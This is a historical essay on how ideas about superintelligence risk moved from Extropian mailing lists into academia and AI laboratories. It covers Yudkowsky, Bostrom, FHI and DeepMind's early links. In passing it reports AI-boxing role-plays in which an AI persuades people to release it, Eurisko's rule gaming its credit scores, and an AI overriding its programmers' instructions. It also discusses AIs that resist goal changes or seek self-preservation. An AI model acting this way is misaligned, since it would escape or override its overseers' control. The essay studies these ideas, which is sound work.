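| 0 | Those already in everyday use | Most people |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Readers of *Wired* |
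| 2 | An end to ageing, travel between planets | Science-fiction fans |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading | Extropians |
| 4 | The singularity and superintelligence | Singularitarians |

He advised against introducing anyone to ideas more than one level above their own. Someone who has just got used to virtual reality might listen to a case for ending ageing, but uploading would only frighten them. On SL4, members could take the top level for granted and discuss the details. Wei Dai started threads there on "supergoal stability" in 2002 and "'friendly' humans?" in 2003, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

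The scale was useful for deciding how to explain things, but Yudkowsky also used it to decide whose criticism counted. In March 2001 the novelist Charlie Stross wrote on the Extropians list that the movement needed critics. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that one member, Samantha Atkins, was a useful critic, but that the people under discussion were not, because asking hard questions took intelligence and "future-shock-adaption". Some of them may well have been panicking, but a group that listens only to people comfortable with the singularity will hear little from those who doubt it will happen.

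### Creating Friendly AI

In February 1999 Yudkowsky wanted programmers to keep arbitrary goals out of an AI, but a year later he proposed including some. Den Otter trusted no AI and wanted a group of people to upload themselves at the same moment, so that nobody got ahead. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) replied that nobody could upload a thousand people at once before 2015, but that a seed AI with "Sysop instructions" was realistic by then. The Sysop, short for system operator, was an AI that would run all the matter in the solar system roughly as an operating system runs a computer, and stop people from harming one another. He admitted there was a significant probability that "God knows what" would override the instructions.

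He developed this into a document of nearly 300 pages. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI" for AI that helps people and doesn't harm them, once it is advanced enough to make plans in the real world. He ruled out any method that relied on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because a machine that improved itself would outgrow it. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the machine by force. (In 2002 he took part in some role-plays about confining an AI, which Bostrom cited as preliminary evidence that a superintelligence might persuade people to release it.)

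The design has one goal at the top, Friendliness, and the AI wants everything else only as a means to it. Suppose the AI wants more memory because that would help it cure a disease. If it learns that the extra memory won't help, it should stop wanting the memory. People don't work like this. Someone who starts out wanting money for their family may end up neglecting the family for the money. Yudkowsky lists "subgoal stomp", in which a means replaces the end it was meant to serve, as one of the possible failures. In the argument with den Otter, Yudkowsky (2000) had called this a mistake that even simple planning programs could avoid.

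Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, could modify its own rules. Yudkowsky considered it the best existing example of a seed AI. The program credited its rules for useful discoveries, and one rule had earned a high score by adding its own name to discoveries that other rules had made.

The other main part of the design deals with programmers' mistakes. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, though both want fewer accidents. A Friendly AI running the traffic should find out which side is safer, even if its programmer was a Dexter who told it to keep right. More generally, it should treat what its programmers tell it as fallible evidence about what is Friendly. If a tired programmer types the opposite of what he means, the AI should recognize the mistake. Yudkowsky's ideal version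 would do the right thing even if every programmer was mistaken about what that was.

This improves on a list of commands, and it answers part of the objection Yudkowsky made to Bostrom in 1998, since an error in the starting values need not last forever. But an AI that can correct its programmers needs some standard for telling a correction from a new mistake, and the programmers have to supply that too. When he had to summarise Friendliness, Yudkowsky offered "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and added that this summary was meant for fellow humans and not for a young AI.

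Yudkowsky devoted about 30 pages to warning against imagining AIs as people. In stories, AIs are enemies who might revolt, allies who might betray us or comrades whose affection might fail. He traced all three to social instincts, including selfishness, that humans evolved for dealing with one another. A person who is hit wants to hit back, but an AI would do so only if it concluded that retaliation served one of its goals. He called a political rebellion by AIs absurd.

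In 2001, the idea that an AI would lack the spite evolution gave people seemed mostly good news. But evolution also gave people their kindness, so a machine without evolved spite would have no reason to be kind either. Yudkowsky discussed a sceptic's example in which people ask an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, and it kills everyone by turning the solar system into computers to work on the proof. He replied that the story disturbs us because we immediately know that this is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood how we know it might need no special safeguards. Bostrom had already answered this in 1999, when he said that understanding was not enough without the will.

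The document's policy section opposes regulation and relinquishment, which the contents page marks with minus signs, and favors "Selective Support", which it marks with a plus sign. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, thought that opposing regulation was the document's fundamental error and that safe AI would need a political process (*Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, 2003). Yudkowsky had written that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and that regulation was unnecessary because the most advanced projects would attract the people best able to handle the problem. By his own later account, he had been running such a project at the time and had badly misjudged the danger.

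Yudkowsky later told readers of his homepage to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happened to share his name. He kept the warning about human instincts and the idea that a goal can be mistaken, but he raised the standard of proof he required. In 2008 his critic Atkins asked whether anyone could ever be certain that a design would not destroy humanity. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted a precise statement of Friendliness and a mathematical proof that the AI had it when switched on, assuming the chips worked. He also gave up the idea that the AI should become a better moral philosopher than its makers, and that people would trust it over them. By 2004 he wanted it to work out what humanity would choose.

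### When did he change his mind?

In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky dates the change to late 2002. He looked back at his 1997 AI proposals, realised what they would have done, and "everything fell into place at once". He writes that he had avoided changing his plans for six years. He had argued carefully for taking a risk, and only now saw that it could kill him however good his arguments were. He had to stop and say that he did not yet know how to do this, which he found hard because people in his field get little respect if they are not ready to write code.

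Yudkowsky's writings from the time show a slower change that began earlier. In December 1998 he was willing to accept that exterminating humanity might be right. By March 2000 he was instructing his imaginary AI to protect people. In the spring of 2001 somebody on the Extropians list doubted that it would matter to the cosmos if other humans replaced the present ones. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that this would be an extinction that "violated the rights of six billion individuals", and that it would make history worse even if everything afterwards was the same. A few weeks later, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he wrote that humanity's future depended on getting the AI's goals right.

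The two versions fit together better if he changed his mind twice. Between 1999 and 2001 he stopped expecting a superintelligence to be good without anyone's help. In late 2002, if his memory is right, he stopped thinking it was safe to go ahead and build one. In the essay, he says that he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI in 2001 but still didn't stop, because he could not really believe in failure. The earlier date is well documented, but the evidence for the later one is mostly his own recollection six years afterwards. His post of 9 December 2002 doesn't confirm the later date. In it he regretted that humanity was not funding intelligence enhancement while Moore's law "goes on ticking", which he could have written before or after the second change. He was too hard on himself in claiming that he hadn't been updating for six years, since he had reversed his position on whether designers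 should choose an AI's goals.

Yudkowsky (2004) explained to SL4 how he came to make the original mistake. When he was a child, his parents and other people kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, got used to arguing against it, and so set himself up "to make the later mistake in the case of AIs". This may be true, but he also had a philosophical argument for the mistaken view, and it had taken Bostrom months to find its flaws.

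Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected to the second change in a reply to the 2008 essay. He thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that waited for the solution would come second and its work would make no difference. He preferred to make the first such machine as safe as possible. Vladimir Nesov, defending Yudkowsky, answered that safety is a very small target and that a near miss would still be a complete failure.

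Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement between Legg and Nesov. A team that waits might have a 10 per cent chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 90 per cent chance of a good result, or 9 per cent overall. Legg's team, which takes some care but doesn't wait, might have a 50 per cent chance of finishing first and a 30 per cent chance of a good result if it does, or 15 per cent overall. But if Nesov is right and partial care succeeds only 1 per cent of the time, that total falls to half a per cent. Which strategy is better depends on how much partial care achieves, and neither man had evidence about that.

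Yudkowsky had once wanted to start an intelligence explosion and now feared that somebody would, but he still expected it to be fast. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a critical review of his forecasting record, argues that great confidence in a fast explosion was unreasonable in the early 2000s, because the case for it had significant gaps and its supporters had not dealt with many possible objections.

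Ben Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in years, in a quotation printed above its preface. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) agreed that advanced AI might endanger humanity's existence. He objected to the stronger claim that it would very probably kill everyone unless somebody first proved it safe. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for this claim, so he pieced one together himself. Its first premise was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unlikely to care about people. Goertzel replied that nobody would build an AI by picking a mind at random. This is a fair objection, and a defender of the strong claim has to show that the ways engineers actually build AIs also tend to miss human values.

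### Who thought of the paperclips?

The best-known illustration of the new view is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which destroys humanity to get the materials. The earliest surviving mention is by Yudkowsky, who wrote on the Extropians list on 11 March 2003 about hostile AIs with no qualities except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He said he would have been less disturbed if he had thought they would have any other qualities. The remark is half a sentence long, and he doesn't introduce paperclips as a new idea.

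Bostrom used the example twice in his paper on ethical issues in advanced AI, which he had presented at a conference in Baden-Baden between 28 July and 2 August that year, three years before the journal version. He first argues that an artificial mind need not have human motives, and that it could have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and "resist with all its might" any attempt to change that goal. Later he imagines well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing an AI's goals, so that it turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He cites Yudkowsky elsewhere in the paper but credits nobody for the paperclips.

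So Yudkowsky was first in public by more than four months, and Bostrom wrote the first surviving account that explains the idea. This doesn't show who invented it. Authors usually finish conference papers months in advance, so Bostrom may have written his before March. The two men also knew each other's work and could have discussed the example privately. Yudkowsky believes he described it in an earlier message, about an AI that fills space with molecules shaped like paperclips. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the message, but nobody seems to have produced it. Yudkowsky (2004) mentioned "making lots of paperclips" on SL4 that February without explaining it, so by then his readers evidently knew what he meant.

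Reference works don't settle who came up with the paperclip maximiser either. Successive versions of the entry on it at the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, credit first Bostrom in 2003, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky "circa 2003", and finally Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. The editors also renamed the paperclip maximiser the "squiggle maximizer" because they thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from it.

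The paperclip story is usually told as a lesson about people choosing a bad goal. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on Bostrom in a 2025 book, somebody tells an AI to improve the output of a paperclip factory, and it obeys far too well. Norbert Wiener described the same danger in 1960, using a bottle factory. It also arises with goals that sound kind. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* describes an AI that is meant to make people happy and measures happiness by smiles. It might rearrange everybody's face, or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

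Yudkowsky says he intended a lesson about a goal that nobody chose. If engineers train a robot to find its way out of mazes, and every training maze has a green lamp by the exit, the robot may learn to look for green lamps. The engineers specified and rewarded the right goal, but the robot pursues a different one, and they won't notice until the lamp is somewhere other than the exit. A superintelligence might similarly end up with the goal of making molecules shaped like paperclips, even though nobody had ever mentioned paperclips to it. Researchers now call it a failure of outer alignment when designers choose a bad goal, and a failure of inner alignment when the machine develops a goal they didn't intend.

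The second problem is worse for the designers, because they could describe human values perfectly and still get a machine that pursues something else. But neither author made this point clearly in 2003. Yudkowsky's half-sentence leaves out where the AI's goal came from. Bostrom blames a mistake in designing the goal system, which could be either kind of failure. The factory order for paperclips isn't in his paper and was added by people who retold the story.

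Both versions show why such a machine would be dangerous without hating anyone. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the machine as an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, counting how long each one lasts. It would seek matter and energy, learn science and spread through the galaxies, since all of these lead to more paperclips, as they would to more of almost anything else. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. People would be in danger because they are "made of atoms it can use for something else".

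Bostrom still recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", for the same reason Yudkowsky had once given. If superintelligence comes first, it can protect us from nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology comes first, we have to survive both. Suppose nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 30 per cent chance. Building superintelligence first gives a 70 per cent chance of survival, and building it second gives 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent. But if people used the extra time to cut the danger from superintelligence to below 12.5 per cent, waiting would be safer. By the summer of 2003 Yudkowsky, on his own account, had already decided to wait.

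### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (May 2004), Yudkowsky proposed the goal he thought people should give an AI. He planned "to have an unexpected insight" in late June and warned that the document would stay current only until then.

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. If you hand him box A, you have done as he said, but he would have asked for box B if he knew what you know. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act on the same principle for all of humanity, by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. "Extrapolated" refers to this working out, and "volition" means roughly what someone would choose.

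"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where these improved wishes agree. Suppose almost everyone, knowing all the facts, would want an end to malaria, but people would still disagree about whether to upload themselves. The AI would end malaria and leave uploading to individuals. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need more agreement to push humanity towards one narrow future than to rule something out. He hoped the plan would also remove a reason for people to fight over who built the AI, because its makers' wishes would count no more than anyone else's.

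Part of the idea had appeared in Bostrom's paper the year before. He suggested asking a superintelligence how we would have judged outcomes if we had thought about them for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. Bostrom had people consult the machine when they were unsure, whereas Yudkowsky made the answer the machine's goal.

Fred is an easy case because he is missing one fact and we can be sure what he would say if he knew it. For most questions there may be no single answer. A person might end up with different values depending on the order in which they read the same books, and the AI would have to decide which version of the person was the improved one. The designers would have to settle in advance how it decides, which would give them back some of the influence Yudkowsky wanted to take away.

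Tim Tyler, another commenter on the 2008 essay, complained that the document repeatedly uses the words "human" and "humanity" but never defines them. If humans have all the rights and machines have none, he argued, machines will have a strong reason to pass themselves off as human. Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had similarly asked Bostrom to define "human" for a machine that would take the definition literally.

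According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Wei Dai proposed a simpler goal for a superintelligence in January 2010. Extra resources stop helping with most human values at some point, since nobody can use a billion friends. A few values, such as the wish for as many happy lives as possible, have no such limit. If values simply add up, a superintelligence that had only the second kind could obtain nearly all the possible value. This goal would be easier to specify, but a person who mainly cares about the first kind might lose everything that matters to them.

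Four months later Dai published *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a story set in 2045. The Singularity Institute is a week away from switching on its Friendly AI, which will give every human being equal weight. Its rival, Dr. Evil, is too far behind to catch up, but he knows how to upload people. He plans to upload himself and make a trillion copies, which would leave the rest of humanity with less than 1 per cent of the total weight.

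## How did the ideas reach universities, funders and AI laboratories?

Yudkowsky published his designs on his own websites, without editorial review. Bostrom took the same subject to academic journals, starting a year before their argument about morality. A draft of his first paper on it, dated 10 December 1997, survives on someone else's website (Bostrom, 1997). The *International Journal of Futures Studies* published the finished version, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the next year. The paper outlined a case for expecting superintelligence by about 2033 (Bostrom, 1998).

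Most of the case concerned hardware. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with some 5,000 connections that carry around a hundred signals a second, and Bostrom assumed five bits per signal. That comes to roughly 10^17 operations a second, the figure Yudkowsky had used on the Extropians list. Moravec had estimated 10^14 for the whole brain by comparing the retina with robot-vision programs that do a similar job. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12. If computing power doubled every twelve to eighteen months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. For the software, Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would need fifteen years to learn enough about the brain for programmers to copy its methods.

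In 2005 he added a postscript saying that a supercomputer had passed the lower figure, but that nobody seemed to have made a dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he explained that he had only meant to make the case for an early date, and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent.

### One passage, before and after

The draft and the published paper differ most where Bostrom asks whether people will choose to build superintelligence.

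| | Draft, 1997 | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Political opposition to AI is | "easy to imagine" | "conceivable" |
| The danger | "dangers to the continued existence of the human species" | Superintelligence "might be seen to pose a threat" |
| The disputed problem | How to "contain that danger" | How to arrange the machines' "motivation systems" |
| Policy-makers would want to rule out | An "artilect revolution" | Danger to "human interests" |
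| A war over whether to build AI | Mentioned | Left out |

"Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", was a favourite word of the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. He thought a great war might break out between "cosmists", who want to build such machines, and "terras", who don't. Bostrom dropped the word and any mention of the war. He also distanced himself somewhat from the danger by describing it as something other people might see.

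These changes made the passage easier for an academic to take seriously, but Bostrom also improved the argument. He had moved from confining a dangerous machine to giving it motives that would make it harmless, the position he defended against Yudkowsky in December 1998. The version on his website is marked as revised on 25 October 1998, so he may have changed some of the wording after the journal received it, but apparently before the dispute with Yudkowsky began. He kept his prediction that people would probably build such machines even without a guarantee of safety.

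At least three of the five people Bostrom thanked for suggestions on the journal paper were Extropians: Hal Finney, Robin Hanson and the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg.

He adapted his appeals for help in a similar way. In *FAQ*, posted to the Extropians list in August 1998, Bostrom (1998) wrote that the big question was how to make superintelligence benefit humans rather than harm them, and that answering it would take economists, military strategists and science-fiction writers, among others. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000), later printed in the journal *Futures*, addressed the appeal to philosophers. Five people wrote commentaries on it, and Bostrom's reply, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, reduced his position to three claims: there is a substantial probability that machines will outsmart us within 50 years, the consequences would be immense, and so the possibility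 deserves serious attention. A reader could accept all three without believing that the machines would probably be hostile.

### The journal that printed "existential risk"

Bostrom introduced his best-known term in a journal he had helped to start. According to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*, he and the philosopher David Pearce founded it in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. It later became the Journal of Evolution and Technology, whose contents list begins with articles by Moravec and Hanson. The official history dates the renaming to November 2004, but the new name already appears on a journal page with a 2003 copyright notice.

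Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that these risks need separate study because people learn to handle danger by trial and error, which is impossible after extinction. He then listed ways intelligent life might suddenly end, roughly in order of probability. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the risk that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down.

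His example, a machine that turns the solar system into a computer to solve a mathematical problem, is almost the same as the one in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. He refers readers to a draft of that document and uses Yudkowsky's terms to describe the mistake as promoting a "subgoal" to a "supergoal". He also cites Vinge's essay in *Whole Earth Review*, Hanson's article on uploads from *Extropy* and the Extropians' discussion of the singularity. These citations are better evidence than people's memories that the ideas were transferred from these sources.

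According to Oxford University's catalogue, Bostrom's *Existential risks* was peer reviewed, and he was at Yale when it appeared. The referees' names are not public. If the referees were transhumanists like Bostrom, they could still have caught errors, but they would have been less likely to challenge assumptions all transhumanists shared.

### An institute at Oxford

In 2005 James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million. A small part of the gift funded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), with Bostrom as director. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom heard of Martin's plans from the philosopher Julian Savulescu and made his case to the university's development office. In another version, Oxford seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for donors, but Ough calls this institute lore, and *The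 Misfit Prodigy* also tells it as hearsay.

The money is better documented. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of Bostrom's first employees, gives these figures, among others:

| Years | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | The same school, for work on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
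| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, a charity | $1.8 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

Few of the early funders paid for work on AI. The European Union supported a project on the ethics of human enhancement, and Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were all relying on the same faulty models of catastrophe. Sandberg recalls that the staff felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic, sometimes on less relevant subjects, "just to pay the bills". Martin's school gave them a base at Oxford, and they fitted their work on superintelligence around what their funders wanted.

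Yudkowsky spoke at a conference on global catastrophic risks that FHI held in 2008. Oxford University Press published the accompanying book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky, who has no degree, wrote its chapters on errors of judgement and AI. In the AI chapter he retells a story about researchers who train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network does this perfectly, but somebody then notices that all the tanks were photographed on cloudy days and that the network has learned to recognise clouds. The incident may never have happened, but it let him explain to any engineer, without mentioning the singularity, how a machine can learn the wrong thing.

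Bostrom began a book about existential risks in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing and became *Superintelligence* (2014). It was a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject, according to Ough. FHI's income increased greatly only after the book was published. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant alone was about three times what Martin's school, Amlin and private donors had given in the institute's first decade.

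Some academics noticed where the book's framework came from. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Pueyo (2018) traces it to Yudkowsky's 2001 work, in which the first superintelligence is friendly or hostile depending on the goals its programmers give it. Pueyo objects that this turns a political problem into a technical one. He imagines machines that do exactly what the market rewards. In this scenario, firms that keep their earnings and grow displace firms that pay dividends, so in the end even the owners get nothing.

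Moravec had made a similar argument about competition in *Extropy*, and Bostrom kept it when he wrote for academics. In his 2002 paper, he worried that beings who spend time on what they enjoy might lose out to beings who only compete. He thought only a single authority at the top, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, could prevent this. But Pueyo is right about the emphasis, since a friendly superintelligence would still depend on its programmers getting the goals right.

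### Blogs, summits and DeepMind

FHI also helped to start Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality and the future, in November 2006. Its main writers were Hanson and Yudkowsky, who had earlier argued on the Extropians list. The blog had Oxford's backing and a much larger audience than the list, and in 2008 they used it to continue their old dispute about how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Sandberg calls the blog a seed for LessWrong, which opened in 2009 with Yudkowsky's essays from Overcoming Bias as its core.

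Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, says he came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and then arranged to meet him. He began donating to the Singularity Institute, and in 2012 he helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose first executive director had been FHI's administrator. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had started donating to the Singularity Institute earlier and gave more than $1 million in total, according to its own donor lists.

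Thiel also supported the Singularity Summits, public conferences that the institute ran from 2006 to 2012. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Max More spoke alongside established scientists at the first, held at Stanford University. The philosopher David Chalmers later wrote that an invitation to the 2009 Summit had spurred him to think further about the singularity. This led to a long article in an academic journal in 2010, the most careful philosophical treatment of the intelligence explosion up to then.

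Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Summit, the year they founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman. The institute's Canadian branch had already given Legg a prize for his doctoral work. Hassabis has said in interviews that he and Legg met Thiel through the Summit and talked to him about chess before they asked him for money. Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Tallinn invested too.

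In January 2011 Hassabis spoke at FHI's first conference on AI. Sandberg prints a photograph of the talk and says participants received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. The programmes and the photograph show that DeepMind's founders knew these people from the start, but the story about Thiel depends on Hassabis's memory. None of this evidence shows that the institute gave them the idea for the company. Legg had studied machine intelligence under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, and in 2008 he had rejected Yudkowsky's advice to hold back.

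### Puerto Rico, 2015

Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers, including some from DeepMind, together with people from FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, at a private meeting in Puerto Rico. Afterwards the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including many leading AI researchers.

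The letter did not mention extinction, and an accompanying list of research priorities covered self-driving cars, weapons and unemployment as well as the control of superintelligence. That made the letter easy to sign, so the signatures are weak evidence that AI researchers had accepted Bostrom's argument. They do show that a researcher could now support work on AI safety without embarrassment.

Musk gave $10 million a few days later. That summer the institute distributed about $7 million, mostly from Musk, to 37 projects. About a quarter of it, $1.8 million, went to FHI's researchers. Much of the rest went to university computer scientists who had never belonged to the older network. The grants gave them a financial reason to take an interest in its questions.

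### Whom did Jan Leike thank?

Jan Leike wrote his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), at the Australian National University, before leading alignment work at OpenAI and then moving to Anthropic. In the thesis, he thanks Marcus Hutter "first and foremost", for his supervision and for the theory that made the thesis possible. He also thanks MIRI for enabling him to run research workshops, and MIRI, FHI and DeepMind, among others, for supporting his travel. He thanks four fellow students for encouraging him to read more of LessWrong and of Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who had written for LessWrong.

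Credit for the mathematics mostly follows the same order. Hutter's theory describes an ideal agent, AIXI, which considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and acts to get the most reward. Leike proved that AIXI can behave very badly if it starts with the wrong assumptions. For example, if AIXI is almost sure that leaving a mediocre routine will end all future reward, it will keep to the routine as long as it yields a little reward, and never find out that the assumption was wrong.

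However, Leike used an idea from MIRI for one result. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. Each has to predict an opponent who is predicting them, so the reasoning can become circular. Benya Fallenstein and colleagues at MIRI had proposed an imaginary device, a "reflective oracle", that answers questions about such players and chooses at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. Leike used reflective oracles to prove that agents with a suitable learning method will come close to playing their best responses to one another. In matching pennies, they end up showing each side about half the time.

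Leike is less friendly to the tradition in his introduction. He writes that serious researchers had avoided human-level AI for decades, and that the void "was filled mostly by crackpots", whom he doesn't name. He then lists Bostrom, along with Chalmers and Hutter, among the "well-known scientists" who had made the subject respectable again. In the conclusion he cites Good and Vinge on the intelligence explosion, and copies the definition of existential risk from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which had appeared in a transhumanist journal fourteen years before this computer-science thesis.

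Leike's acknowledgements list people who helped him, but he may also have been influenced by writers he didn't thank, and he is only one researcher. Still, his thesis is consistent with established computer science supplying most of the methods, while the network around MIRI and FHI supplied workshops, travel money, reading and reasons to worry about AI.

### The route through computer science

Computer scientists could have reached these worries without the Extropians, since Wiener's warning had appeared in *Science* and Good's argument in a technical series. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, is the best example. In 1995, two years before Bostrom's draft, he and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their standard AI textbook by asking what would happen if the field succeeded. When Russell later explained the problem of giving machines the wrong objective, he often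 quoted Wiener.

Most of his colleagues had access to the same literature and drew a different conclusion. In 2009 the main American association of AI researchers held a meeting on the long-term future of AI at Asilomar in California. The participants were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion but wanted more research on preventing unexpected behaviour in complex systems.

By the time Russell began to campaign on the issue, he was also in contact with Bostrom's circle. The 2010 edition of the textbook discusses Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. In September 2013 Russell gave the keynote at a conference FHI hosted in Oxford. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote the research priorities that accompanied the 2015 letter. Dewey was one of the first technical researchers FHI had hired to work on AI safety. The 1995 edition of the textbook suggests that Russell would have worried about AI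 anyway, but it is less clear whether he would have found an organised field to join.

Russell's support mattered because many AI researchers doubted there was any real science in AI safety. They could dismiss Bostrom as a philosopher and Yudkowsky as an amateur, but many of them had learned AI from Russell's textbook. Sandberg says their doubts were one reason FHI's staff began to publish at AI conferences.

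## What did small presses and accelerationist writers make of the same ideas?

While Bostrom was writing about superintelligence in academic journals, other writers drew very different conclusions from much the same material. The terrorist Ted Kaczynski wanted to bring down industrial society before people became unable to live without machines. Hugo de Garis, who built artificial brains for a living, expected billions of people to die in a war over them. Others wanted the machines sooner, some because they hoped to live forever.

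These writers mostly worked separately from AI risk researchers and had little influence on the research. Their clearest effects were on individual texts. A passage by Ted Kaczynski helped alarm Bill Joy into writing his essay for *Wired*, and Hugo de Garis's vocabulary appeared in a draft by Bostrom but was later removed.

### The Unabomber's passage

Between 1978 and 1995, Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 others with home-made bombs. In 1995 he offered to stop if a major newspaper printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. The *Washington Post* printed it that September, and the *New York Times* shared the cost.

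Only a few of the 232 numbered paragraphs in Kaczynski's *Industrial Society and Its Future* concern AI. He supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, and that people let the machines make their own decisions because these give better results. Society would grow more complicated until nobody could run it without the machines, and turning them off "would amount to suicide". He doesn't expect the machines to revolt, or anyone to hand over power on purpose.

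People could lose control of an electricity grid without ever deciding to give it up. At first, software advises the engineers, who overrule it when it is wrong. It is rarely wrong, so they check it less, and the company adds thousands of small solar plants and batteries that only the software can balance. Eventually the last engineer who could balance the grid by hand retires.

Kaczynski also considers what happens if people do keep control. A tiny elite would then own the important machines and no longer need anyone else's work. It might kill everybody else if it were ruthless, or look after them if it were kind, though they would then have the status of "domestic animals".

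The argument about dependence doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a machine with the wrong goal, so someone who rejects Yudkowsky's case can still accept it. It wasn't new, since Samuel Butler had suggested in 1863 that our servitude to machines might already have begun. In *Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski (2010) credits Butler with an early version of the claim that technology escapes human control.

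Kaczynski drew a more unusual conclusion. He argued that because nobody can steer technology, people should make technological society collapse, and soon, because a later collapse would be worse. But people can sometimes steer technology. The manifesto mentions damage to the ozone layer as one of the system's unknown dangers, yet governments had already agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, and the layer is now slowly recovering. AI may be much harder to control than refrigerants, but showing that would take an argument specific to AI, and Kaczynski's was about technology in general.

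Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage by Kaczynski in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (Viking, 1999) and named him only on the next page. Joy found it there and reprinted it in *Wired* in April 2000. In 2010 the small press Feral House published *Technological Slavery*, an enlarged version of a book that the Swiss publisher Éditions Xenia had released in 2008, with 400 copies in English. In a note, the publisher states that Kaczynski killed three people and that the firm is not justifying his crimes. According to a bookseller's description, Kaczynski received no payment, and part of the revenue went to the American Red Cross.

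The same note quotes Joy misleadingly. It joins two of his sentences and omits, without an ellipsis, the sentence that stood between them in *Wired*, which called the bombings "murderous and, in my view, criminally insane". Joy had also seen some merit in the reasoning of "this single passage", but Feral House replaced those words with "[Kaczynski's writing]".

In the foreword, Kaczynski cites Joy, the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner to show that fear of technology is "not an eccentric opinion". Rees and Posner may have reached their views independently, but Joy was partly repeating an argument he had got from Kaczynski.

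### An anarchist reads *Extropy*

The anarchist writer John Filiss attacked uploading in an essay whose latest sources date from 1994. He had evidently read *Extropy* with care, since he cites issues 9 to 13. He quotes Robin Hanson's description of uploads 7 mm tall, who would glow like Tinkerbell and might live under an artificial sun that rises 260 times a day.

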